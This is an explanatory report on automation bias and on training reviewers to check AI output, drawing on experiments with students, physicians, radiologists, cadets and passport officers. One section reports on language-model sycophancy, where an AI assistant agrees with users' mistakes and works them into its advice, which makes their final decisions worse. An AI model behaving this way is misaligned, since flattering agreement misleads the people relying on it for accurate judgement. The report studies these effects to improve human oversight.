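| Rating of own decisions (of 5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

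The instruction about responsibility did not significantly change how much participants checked or how well they chose. It seemed to make them feel more responsible, scoring 3.5 on a five-point scale compared with about 2.6 for those who read only the general description. But the questionnaire asked whether they had checked the system because they felt responsible under data protection law, which only this group had read about, so they may have recognised the wording.

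People who read about system errors opened significantly more detail pages for the first job than people given only general information. For the second job, the significant differences were in the chatbot transcripts, which could not reveal the planted errors. The evidence of more checking is also inconsistent, because for the first job the group that read about errors clicked on the applicants' main pages slightly more often but averaged only 121 seconds on them, compared with 234 seconds for the group given general information.

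They also did not choose significantly better applicants, although they rated their own decisions more highly. Part of that rating came from questions about whether they had considered all the information, so the rating may reflect their effort more than their confidence in the result.

The experiment was too small to show that information about errors works and responsibility does not. For the first job, the responsibility group opened about two more detail pages than the group with general information, but the margin of error runs from four fewer to eight more. The difference of about five pages between the responsibility and error groups could also easily be chance. Kupfer and colleagues planned the experiment to detect medium-sized effects of 0.4 standard deviations. With about 30 people in each group, a comparison between two groups would detect an effect of that size only about a third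 of the time.

The task also left little room for improvement, since every group chose more than four of the five suitable applicants on average. Participants who opened more detail pages tended to choose more of the suitable applicants, with a correlation of 0.49 for the first job and 0.34 for the second. Even if the extra checking caused the entire correlation, the seven additional pages that the error group opened for the first job would have added only about a quarter of a suitable applicant per person. The experiment would probably not have detected a gain that small.

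Kupfer and colleagues suggest that responsibility may improve performance when people are responsible for their process but not when they are responsible for the outcome. This fits their result only partly, because the researchers told participants both that they were responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain their reasoning. Nobody later asked participants to explain it, so the experiment tested only the effect of expecting to.

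The researchers also varied how the opening screen summarised the applicants. Half of the participants saw a single percentage for each applicant, and half saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Those who saw the single percentage spent less time on this screen (106 seconds compared with 181 for the first job), but did not differ significantly in their other checking or their choices. The effect of the instructions did not depend on the display. These results give little support for Kupfer and colleagues' recommendation to avoid the single score, since one number takes less time to read than three ratings.

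### When fear of blame favours the machine

Accountability can also make reviewers more likely to follow wrong advice. A caseworker who approves the software's mistake can say that she followed the system her agency gave her, but if she wrongly overrules the software, she alone is responsible for the mistake. Agreeing with the software may therefore be her safest choice, even when she has good reason to doubt it.

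Suppose a caseworker would get five times as much blame for wrongly overruling the software as for wrongly following it. If p is the probability that the software is wrong, her expected blame is p for following it and 5 × (1 − p) for overruling it. To minimise blame, she should overrule it only when p is above five-sixths, or about 83%. If she has read the payslips and is 70% sure that the software is wrong, she will still approve its decision. If both mistakes brought equal blame, she would overrule it whenever p was above 50%.

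The reviewer in this example would check thoroughly, and she might even have become better at recognising errors (d′). But the fear of blame raises her response threshold (c), so she acts on less of what she finds. Telling her to check more carefully would not help.

*Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* (2026) suggests that psychiatrists who worry about defending a decision may defer more to automated output. They would remain legally liable for a decision the system had in practice made. The article bases this argument on research on automation bias and defensive medicine, and acknowledges that direct evidence from psychiatry is limited.

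Experiments in other settings show that people who must answer for a decision sometimes favour what is acceptable over what is accurate. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and could lead them to emphasise information that suited the people they answered to. Hall (2015) lists other studies that linked accountability to harmful effects, including flawed performance evaluations and more age stereotyping. None of these findings concerns automated advice, but agreeing with software is the acceptable answer when an employer plainly expects staff to use it.

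It is uncertain how much blame people expect to share with a machine. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warns that a decision aid can become a "moral buffer" that weakens its user's sense of responsibility. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) predicts, by contrast, that people take more responsibility for a bad outcome when their teammate is an AI system than when it is a human. Participants in its first study imagined approving loans with an AI or human teammate, then learned that an audit had found their team responsible for discriminatory lending. The study measures how people assign responsibility after a failure, which may differ from how responsible they feel while deciding whether to open a file.

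An employer can spread blame more evenly between approvals and rejections by changing which decisions reviewers must justify. Many review systems require a written reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for approving it, which makes disagreement easier to criticise. It would be fairer to require a short reason for a random sample of approvals as well as rejections, and to judge each by the evidence available at the time. A caseworker whose approval of a fraud flag was sampled would have to say which payslip supported it.

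## Training people to check generative AI output

Most of the systems described so far give a short verdict, such as a fraud flag or the name of a fault. Generative AI, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, writes whole answers. A caseworker who asks it to summarise a claimant's file and explain whether the claim qualifies must then decide how far to rely on a page of text.

Nobody can tell a reviewer how often text from generative AI is wrong, because it has no fixed error rate. Fraud software makes one kind of decision, so an agency can count its mistakes. A chatbot answers whatever people ask, and its accuracy depends on the question, the wording and the version of the model. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, describe the result as a jagged frontier, where a model does one task well and fails at another that may look equally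 hard to a person. According to a summary from Harvard Business School, professionals have no obvious signal of whether they are facing a task the model does well or one it fails at.

Unlike the students in the flight study, the caseworker also has no instrument to compare the text with. To check a summary of a forty-page file, she has to read the relevant parts of the file, which takes up much of the time the summary saved.

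A language model states an invented payment date as confidently as a real one, so the wording doesn't help a reviewer decide which sentences to check. Fluent text may therefore make automation bias worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

Employers and schools usually respond with courses in AI literacy, which means knowing how AI works and fails and being able to use and judge it. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* that the evidence for such courses among educators comes largely from self-reports, knowledge tests and interviews. In fewer studies, researchers give people wrong AI output after a course and record what they do with it.

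### Reading about ChatGPT

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested training that consisted only of reading a text. They randomly assigned 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school to one of two versions. The short version introduced ChatGPT and described its strengths. The full version also explained how ChatGPT predicts the next piece of a text, what its limitations are and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real errors. Pupils spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the full version and 0.9 minutes on the short one.

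The pupils then attempted eight maths puzzles written for children four or five years younger. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of ChatGPT's worked answer, which was correct for four puzzles and wrong for the other four. Pupils could either use ChatGPT's answer or pick their own from four options.

| | Short text | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 17 | 19 |
| Wrong answers used (over-reliance) | 55.9% | 48.7% |
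| Correct answers rejected (under-reliance) | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Response threshold (c) | 0.51 | 0.15 |

The groups differed significantly in under-reliance but not in over-reliance. The last two rows apply the earlier formulas to the group averages, as an illustration only. At face value, the full text had the same effect as the scepticism course in the invented example, making pupils reject more of ChatGPT's answers and tell right answers from wrong ones less well. But in a sample of 36, chance could easily produce a fall in d′ of this size.

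The result for over-reliance is also very imprecise. The full text might have reduced it by as much as 27 percentage points or increased it by as much as 13. Puppart and Aru doubt that the text made pupils averse to ChatGPT in general, because they think aversion would have reduced over-reliance too. But over-reliance did fall slightly, and the margin of error includes a fall as large as the rise in under-reliance, so general distrust remains a good explanation.

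Some pupils may also have wanted to solve the puzzles themselves, which they could do only by declining ChatGPT's answer. The researchers counted declining as under-reliance whenever that answer was correct. A pupil who declined a correct answer and then worked it out independently could not select it, because the researchers had removed it from the options.

Many pupils also lacked the skill to find the right answer when they doubted ChatGPT's. They rejected a wrong answer 69 times but then chose the right one only 22 times (32%). Guessing among four options would have given 25%. Reading a text about language models would not have taught them to solve logic puzzles. But they could have spotted some of the errors without fully solving the puzzle. In a puzzle about a faulty scale, ChatGPT's reasoning gave one object a weight of minus 200 grams, and 19 of the 36 pupils still used its answer.

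Puppart and Aru found that pupils who took longer over wrong AI answers used fewer of them, and they link over-reliance to fast thinking. But pupils who took longer over correct answers also rejected more of those, so "slow down" may be poor advice for someone who doesn't know what to look for. The full text did not make pupils take longer.

Other short texts have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which five minutes of reading reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, and one by Chiang and Yin in which a short caution about unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust ChatGPT differently from the simulated systems that earlier experiments used.

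The error rate in the Estonian test was also far higher than pupils would meet today, since current models reliably solve school puzzles like these. If a model were wrong 5% of the time and pupils behaved exactly as they did in the experiment, the full text would prevent them from using about four wrong answers in every 1,000 answers and lead them to reject about 168 more correct ones. Pupils would probably reject fewer answers from such an accurate model, so the number of additional correct answers rejected should be lower, but the text would still prevent them from using very few wrong ones.

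### Practising with a chatbot

A two-hour workshop at a French middle school produced more encouraging results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) taught pupils aged 13 to 15 how language models generate text and why they make mistakes. The class then discussed common problems in chatbot answers. In small groups, pupils received a goal and a prompt (the instruction a user types), predicted whether the prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, and judged the result. If the answer fell short, they revised the prompt or asked a further question.

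Two days later, these pupils and others who had not attended the workshop used a chatbot to work on six science problems that had not come up in the workshop. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. The pupils did not know that three of the six prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 40 | 76 |
| Poor prompts accepted | 66.7% | 51.5% |
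| Good prompts accepted | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Sensitivity to prompt quality (d′) | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Final score, out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

The workshop group accepted significantly fewer poor prompts and about as many good ones. But its advantage in d′ was not significant, so the workshop may not have improved pupils' ability to tell good prompts from poor ones. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop helped pupils act on a problem once they had noticed it.

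The follow-up questions support that interpretation. Workshop pupils asked them about twice as often when the first answer was likely to be inadequate. Workshop pupils who asked more gave better final answers, whereas the other pupils gained nothing from asking. Workshop pupils may have asked better questions, but the researchers could not check this because they did not collect the conversations, to protect the pupils' privacy.

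Rejecting a good prompt also seemed to do less harm after the workshop. Pupils who had not attended scored about four points lower when they replaced a good prompt with their own than when they accepted it, while workshop pupils scored no lower. Under-reliance does less harm when people can produce a decent alternative, and the Estonian pupils mostly could not.

These results concern prompts more than errors in the answers. The closest measure of error detection was whether pupils judged an answer correct, and the workshop group's judgements depended more on whether the prompt was good or poor. But the workshop did not cover checking facts against outside sources, which a caseworker with an AI summary would need to do.

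The comparison between the groups is also weaker than in a randomised experiment. The researchers assigned whole classes to groups according to their timetables, so one group may have been better at science from the start. Their analysis treated pupils in the same class as independent, which can make a chance difference look significant. Roughly a quarter of the pupils who attended the workshop, 27 in all, were absent on the day of the test. If they were less keen than their classmates, their absence made the workshop look more effective. The researchers excluded another 19 pupils for not finishing all six problems.

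Comparing the French workshop with the Estonian reading can't show whether practice works better than reading, because the workshop lasted nearly thirty times as long, included explanation as well as practice, and was followed by a different task. The Berlin experiments give some reason to think practice helps more, since people who had experienced a system's failures in training caught more missed alarms than people who had only heard a warning. To isolate the effect of practice, researchers would have to give one group two hours of explanation and another two hours of practice, then test both on the same mixture of right and wrong answers.

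### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

Professionals can remain vulnerable after a much longer course. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered the capabilities of language models, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. According to FindATrial's page *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis*, participants needed at least 10 hours of instruction, including hands-on practice.

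Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations and conventional medical resources, and according to NEJM Clinician about 70% consulted ChatGPT. Half of the physicians had access to error-free recommendations, while the other half had access to a set in which the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

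| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, reasoning scores differed by 14 percentage points, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. These averages include the three cases where the advice had no errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the flawed advice lowered scores on the other three by more than 20 points. On that assumption, the physicians would still have made the right first-choice diagnosis in about 60% of the cases with flawed advice.

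Physicians in the trial were still vulnerable to errors after 20 hours of training, but the training may have had some effect. All 44 had taken the course, so the trial doesn't show whether untrained physicians would have done just as badly with the flawed advice or much worse.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A physician who gets the same error from a textbook or a respected colleague may also make the wrong diagnosis. The trial compared correct advice with wrong advice, both from ChatGPT, so it cannot separate the effect of automation from the effect of being misinformed. Researchers would have to give some physicians the same wrong advice under a colleague's name to separate the two.

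The objection does not rule out automation bias. The physicians had other resources and could ignore ChatGPT, so they meet Jovchevski and colleagues' condition that contrary evidence must be available. But a diagnostic score does not measure whether they looked anything up. Whether the errors reflect automation bias matters most for choosing a remedy. If plausible errors mislead physicians equally whatever the source, physicians need practice in testing a diagnosis against the patient's symptoms, and a course about language models may add little.

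An earlier trial suggests that physicians with AI training can also rely too little on a model. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, those who could consult a language model scored 71.4% on average, compared with 42.6% for those with conventional resources only. But the model alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the physicians who used it. They had evidently not followed some of its good advice, and a course that made them more sceptical could have widened that gap. This trial had no untrained group either.

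Medical students have trouble judging AI's influence even right after a lesson on its limitations. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year students an introductory lecture and then a case to diagnose, first without a chatbot and then with one. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for the rest. Students whose accuracy changed in either direction rated the AI as more influential than the others did. They knew that the AI had changed their minds but apparently not whether the change had helped. The researchers recommend adding a discussion led by a teacher, who can tell students which of their changes were mistakes.

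### Learning to use AI and learning to check it

Many AI courses teach people to get more out of the technology, which can leave them no better at noticing its errors. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found early evidence of this in a 2023 experiment with 758 management consultants. Some had no AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and an overview of prompt engineering, or how to write effective prompts. The overview used videos and documents to show good ways to use the tool.

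About half of the consultants worked on a business case that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. They had to identify which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
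| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Persuasiveness, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Both groups with GPT-4 did significantly worse than the consultants without it. The group with the overview did worst, although chance would produce a gap this large between the two GPT-4 groups 8% to 10% of the time. The group with the overview also spent significantly less time on the case. The overview may have made them more willing to leave the analysis to GPT-4, but the experiment did not test this.

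On separate product-development tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants given the overview produced slightly better work than those given GPT-4 alone, so the overview evidently taught them something about using the tool. GPT-4 is long out of date, and this business case doesn't show what current models get wrong. But the study still shows that a course can improve people's work on tasks the AI does well without protecting them on tasks it does badly.

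The graders, who did not know the correct recommendation, rated the AI-assisted arguments as more coherent and convincing even when the conclusion was wrong. A manager who reads only the finished document is in much the same position and could also be persuaded by a wrong recommendation.

People who know more about AI may also be more overconfident. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked people to solve logic problems from the US law school admission test with ChatGPT and then estimate how well they had done. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, participants did better with ChatGPT but overestimated their performance, even though the researchers paid extra for accurate estimates. Those who considered themselves more AI-literate overestimated their performance more. Most participants rarely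 sent more than one prompt per question, and many just copied in the problem and accepted ChatGPT's solution.

The researchers did not train anyone, so these results do not show that AI literacy courses cause overconfidence. People who are generally confident may rate both their AI literacy and their test performance highly. But an employer who picks staff to review AI output because they describe themselves as experienced users could choose the people least aware of their mistakes.

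Asking a chatbot more questions is not a reliable check either, because language models tend to agree with users who are wrong, a tendency called sycophancy. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) describes an experiment in which 60 people ranked items by their value for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. The AI incorporated users' mistakes into its advice, which made both the advice and the users' final rankings worse. If a caseworker tells a chatbot that a claim looks fraudulent and asks whether it agrees, it may say yes even if she is wrong.

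All participants did the task before and after a lesson in prompting, either general or focused on sycophancy. The training made the AI less likely to copy users' wrong rankings directly, but their errors still affected its answers. A reviewer can apply the same idea by asking the AI for an assessment before giving her own view. This would improve the advice she receives, but she would still have to judge whether it was right.

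Some courses raise people's ratings of their own knowledge without making them more cautious than a comparison lesson does. LLMimic, an exercise described in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), has people play the part of a language model being trained. The 141 people who did it rated their AI literacy at 55.2 points, compared with 51.4 for the 133 people in a control group. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, possibly because both lessons discussed AI's limitations. Neither measure shows whether people could spot a wrong answer.

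### Reminders next to the answer

Reviewers may encounter an error months after taking a course, but an on-screen message can reach them as they read. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared three on-screen aids in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two law school admission questions, saw advice from GPT-4o that was wrong about half the time, and answered again. One group saw a disclaimer after the advice, asking them to verify the information. Another saw highlights on words where the model had been uncertain. A third received the reasoning without a stated answer and had to work out what it implied.

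The table covers cases in which the advice differed from the participant's first answer. The d′ values are again calculations from the group averages.

| | Wrong advice rejected | Correct advice accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 44% | 66% | 0.26 |
| Disclaimer | 56% | 71% | 0.70 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 62% | 52% | 0.36 |
| Answer left unstated | 63% | 58% | 0.53 |

The disclaimer was the simplest of the aids and the only one that significantly improved the balance between accepting correct and wrong advice. With the other two, people rejected more wrong advice but also seemed to reject more correct advice.

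The disclaimer succeeded on the first task but not on the second, in which participants estimated the number of beans in a jar from photographs. Bo and colleagues made twelve comparisons of this balance across the two tasks, so one significant result could be due to chance. The disclaimer also did not significantly improve the accuracy of people's final answers on either task. Participants could not look anything up, so they could only "verify" an answer by thinking about the question again.

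Bo and colleagues expect a fixed disclaimer to lose its effect as people get used to it. Each participant saw only four pieces of advice, while an office worker might see the same disclaimer forty times a day. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* also lists a randomised trial titled *"ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail*, so an employer should not assume that a fixed disclaimer will work.

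People have more reason to keep reading a message that changes with the case. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested such a message with 72 physicians who had already received AI training. All of them could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, and the recommendations for three of those cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a score and a red, amber or green light. The score was the average of ratings from three other language models from different families.

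Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who had only the training, with a margin of error of about six points. The light served as a rough substitute for the gauges in the flight study by suggesting which answers to examine. Unlike those gauges, it can be wrong, and physicians might come to accept every green answer without reading it. If all of the models make the same error, the light will be green even though the answer is wrong. The physicians received the accuracy figure and the light together, so the trial does not show how much each contributed.

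### Choosing what reviewers should practise

Telling people when a language model is likely to fail is harder than telling them that a fraud program has trouble with seasonal workers. Researchers have tried to find patterns in the questions a model gets wrong and teach them to users. In a 2023 attempt, the lessons helped people classify images with image-recognition software but did not help them answer exam questions with a language model. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) examines why the results of that attempt were disappointing.

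The paper found useful patterns in language models' errors for the models and questions it examined, so a lack of learnable patterns is unlikely to be the reason in those cases. Poor methods of finding patterns can still produce misleading lessons. The paper also proposes a different measure of whether the teaching works. In a user study, that measure showed a benefit on a task where people's accuracy had previously shown none. An agency would still need to check whether the teaching improved its caseworkers' final decisions.

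Practice errors may cause algorithm aversion with generative AI too. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 577 people could use an AI tool designed to make errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of the diagrams it drew. People used the tool less after seeing more errors. Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones.

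How people handle false AI output suggests specific habits to practise in training. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* summarises a study of 77 people who used a language model for a quiz, an article summary and a travel plan. The researchers had added plausible false information to the model's answers. People who relied on the model too much often didn't read the task carefully, copied whole paragraphs and accepted false statements despite hesitating over them. Those who relied on it less made sure they understood the task and went through the material in more detail.

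These habits may be signs of a careful person, so teaching them to a careless one might not have the same effect. They would still be easy to try in a course. Trainees could read the source before the AI's summary, mark each statement that would change the decision, and look for the passage that supports it. To score trainees, an instructor could mix false statements with surprising true ones, as Peh and colleagues do. The same exercise could use an AI agent's proposed actions instead of a summary.

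Trainees should not choose all of the test questions themselves. Xiao and colleagues studied an online course that taught 87 university educators to write prompts and evaluate AI output. The educators built and tested chatbots for their own work. The researchers compared those tests with how other people used the chatbots, and the two did not match, as the paper's title indicates. Similarly, a caseworker who tests a chatbot with clear questions about typical claims may miss the errors it makes when a colleague pastes in a disorganized file.

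## What professional training and field records show

Many reviewers have trained for years in the work they check, far more than a short course on AI can offer, but most of that training covers the task itself. A radiologist learns to read scans, for example, but may never have studied how detection software fails or how it affects her judgement.

Research on professionals mostly compares people with more and less experience, so it is evidence about task expertise. Even that comparison is imperfect, because people who stay in a job for fifteen years may have been better at it from the start. There is much less evidence on training about automation. The review *Augmentation or erosion?*, which searched the medical literature up to August 2026, describes one randomised trial relevant to whether such training protects clinicians. This was the trial of physicians with 20 hours of AI training,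 which had no untrained group.

### Radiologists with more and less experience

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed an AI system had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

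| Radiologists | Number | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average. When the suggestion was wrong, they gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but less than half the time. Their advantage of 26 percentage points has a margin of error of about 13 points because the study included only five very experienced radiologists.

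The experienced radiologists probably had this advantage because they were better at telling wrong suggestions from correct ones (a higher d′). Greater suspicion does not seem to explain it, since all three groups departed from correct suggestions about equally often, in 18% to 20% of cases. We can't calculate d′ exactly from these figures, because a radiologist who rejects a wrong suggestion may then choose another wrong rating.

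The experiment cannot show how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because the researchers did not test the radiologists without the system. They acknowledged this limitation, according to Diagnostic Imaging. If an inexperienced radiologist would have rated half of the mammograms correctly on her own, correct suggestions would have raised her accuracy by about 30 points and wrong ones would have lowered it by about 30. The 60-point gap in the table would then combine the two effects. The system also made wrong suggestions far more often than systems in clinical use do, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

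RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) lists possible safeguards suggested by Dratsch, including teaching users how the system produces its results and making them feel accountable, but the experiment tested neither of these.

In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI that marked possible aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). On some scans, the AI marked a harmless variation in a vessel. Inexperienced readers judged 63% of these scans unremarkable without the AI, but 23% when they saw its false marks. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers.

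All three groups did about equally well on these scans when they worked alone. The inexperienced readers could evidently recognise many of the harmless variations, but they gave up that judgement when the AI disagreed. This suggests that experience may protect people partly by making them surer of what they see. But each group contributed only 30 readings of these scans, so the pattern needs confirmation.

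Neither study tested what happens when the software misses something. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. Among the cancers that the AI missed, the median share that readers caught was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Even these professional readers made many more omission errors when they used the software. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the result doesn't show how often readers miss cancers in this way in ordinary screening.

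In an experiment mentioned in the same review, researchers gave physicians identical wrong advice and attributed it to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. In the dispute about physicians and chatbots, this supports the objection that wrong information misleads physicians whatever its source.

### Pathologists who gave up correct estimates

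In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images without advice. Two weeks later, the participants estimated the same images again with help from a working AI model, which was very accurate on about half of them and made substantial errors on the rest.

The AI reduced the average error in the experts' estimates from 14 percentage points to about 12. Doctors also use these estimates to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour for a DNA test, which in this study required 25%. In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, experts switched to the AI's side of that threshold. But these switches did slightly more harm than good, correcting 29 mistakes and replacing 38 correct judgements with wrong ones.

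Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 harmful switches as an automation bias rate of 7%. That figure is a share of all aided estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. The rate must have been higher among cases where the expert was right and the AI was wrong. However, nobody repeated the task without the AI, so some of the switches may have happened without its advice. Pathologists often disagree about tumour percentages, and an estimate near 25% might cross the threshold on a second attempt.

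More experienced participants relied less on the AI. On a scale from 0 (keeping one's own estimate) to 1 (adopting the AI's), average reliance was 0.51. It fell by about 0.06 with each step in experience (under 5 years, 5–10, 10–15 and over 15), or about 0.18 from the least to the most experienced group. However, only two participants had worked for less than five years.

This measure counts a move towards a good estimate the same as a move towards a bad one. Experienced pathologists may have resisted the AI's errors, ignored some useful corrections, or both. The mammography experiment is more informative because its results separate performance on correct suggestions from performance on wrong ones at each level of experience.

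### West Point cadets and the public

The most favourable comparison for professional training comes from Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*. They tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, where all students learn about military technology and the responsible use of AI. They compared the cadets' results with those from 702 members of the public in nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education.

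Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They practised five times with feedback and then did ten timed trials. In most trials, participants gave a first answer, received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomised whether this advice was correct. The table covers only the easier trials with AI advice, in which participants could see everything they needed.

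| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, share of trials with wrong advice, after statistical adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI's advice was correct, share of all these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain this, but acknowledge they cannot prove it.

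Selection could also explain the gap. West Point chooses its students, and fewer than half of the cadets invited to the study completed it. The cadets were more likely than the public to be men and to be studying science or engineering, and they could expect to use such systems in their careers. The public sample answered in 2022, three years before the cadets, and people's experience of AI changed a good deal in between.

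The practice scores suggest another explanation. The public scored 52%, and guessing between two answers gives 50%, so many of them could barely do the task or weren't trying. Somebody who cannot tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take advice. The adjusted figures allow for practice scores, but five attempts are a crude measure of skill. In the same analysis, people with more AI knowledge and experience were not significantly less likely to follow wrong advice, which counts somewhat against the idea that the cadets' lessons about AI protected them.

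Cadets did not seem to accept correct advice more readily than the public did. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin conclude that whatever made cadets less likely to follow wrong advice did not also make them less averse to algorithms. That is possible, because people can learn to question a system without learning when to agree with it.

The measure is too coarse to establish this, however. Cadets received correct advice and kept their first answer in 44% of all trials. About half of the advice was correct, so they kept their first answer in nearly nine out of ten trials with correct advice. In many of those trials, their first answer must already have matched the advice, so they had no reason to change it. A fair comparison would include only trials in which correct advice contradicted the first answer.

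The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, compared with 4.6% when they read that it was still being tested. The public changed their answers about equally often in both conditions. Paying attention to testing is sensible in real life, but it could not help anyone here because the advice was equally accurate either way.

### Passport officers and face recognition

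Years in a job do not always build the skill that reviewing requires. In Australia, face recognition software compares a new passport applicant's photo with existing passport photos to find people who already hold a passport under another name. The software lists the closest matches, and an officer decides whether any of them shows the applicant.

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested this task with real passport photos. Participants had 18 seconds to compare an applicant with eight possible matches and either pick one or decide that the applicant was not among them. The applicant appeared in half of the sets of eight, far more often than in real passport work.

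| Group | People | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who review lists as part of their work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The officers had worked at the passport office for eight years on average, but they did no better than untrained people, and those with more years of service were no more accurate. Always answering that the applicant was absent would have scored 50% but caught no fraud. An earlier study, *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), also found that officers did no better than students, and found no link between their accuracy and their experience or training.

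The specialist examiners did much better, and their response threshold did not differ significantly from the other groups'. They picked the wrong person less often, but were just as likely as the other groups to decide that an applicant was absent when the photo was there. They receive more training than the officers, and they also work with other specialists, discuss cases and receive feedback. Some may have had a natural talent. The passport office had no formal selection test at the time, but people good at matching faces may have been more inclined to become examiners and stay. The study cannot separate these explanations.

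Formal courses seem unlikely to be the main source of skill in matching faces. Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, reviewed eleven courses for police, passport and border staff, and tested four of them. Participants matched faces before and after the course, as did control groups who received other training.

| Course | Trainees | Result compared with the control group |
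|---|---|---|
| Two one-hour online courses | 60 students | No improvement on three tests |
| Half-day course with an instructor | 204 government staff | No improvement on three tests |
| Three-day course with an instructor | 32 police officers and staff | Improvement on two tests, none on realistic casework |

After the three-day course, police trainees scored 93% on a standard test with clear photos. On the test that most resembled their work, which paired good photos with poorer ones such as security-camera images, they scored 72%, and a control group of students scored 71%. The trainees may have learned to compare features that are visible only in good images.

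All eleven courses included practical exercises with feedback, so exercises and feedback do not guarantee improvement. The tests took place soon after training, when any benefit should have been easiest to see. Even so, 93% of the half-day trainees believed the course had made them more accurate, so an agency that judged it by a satisfaction survey would have kept it.

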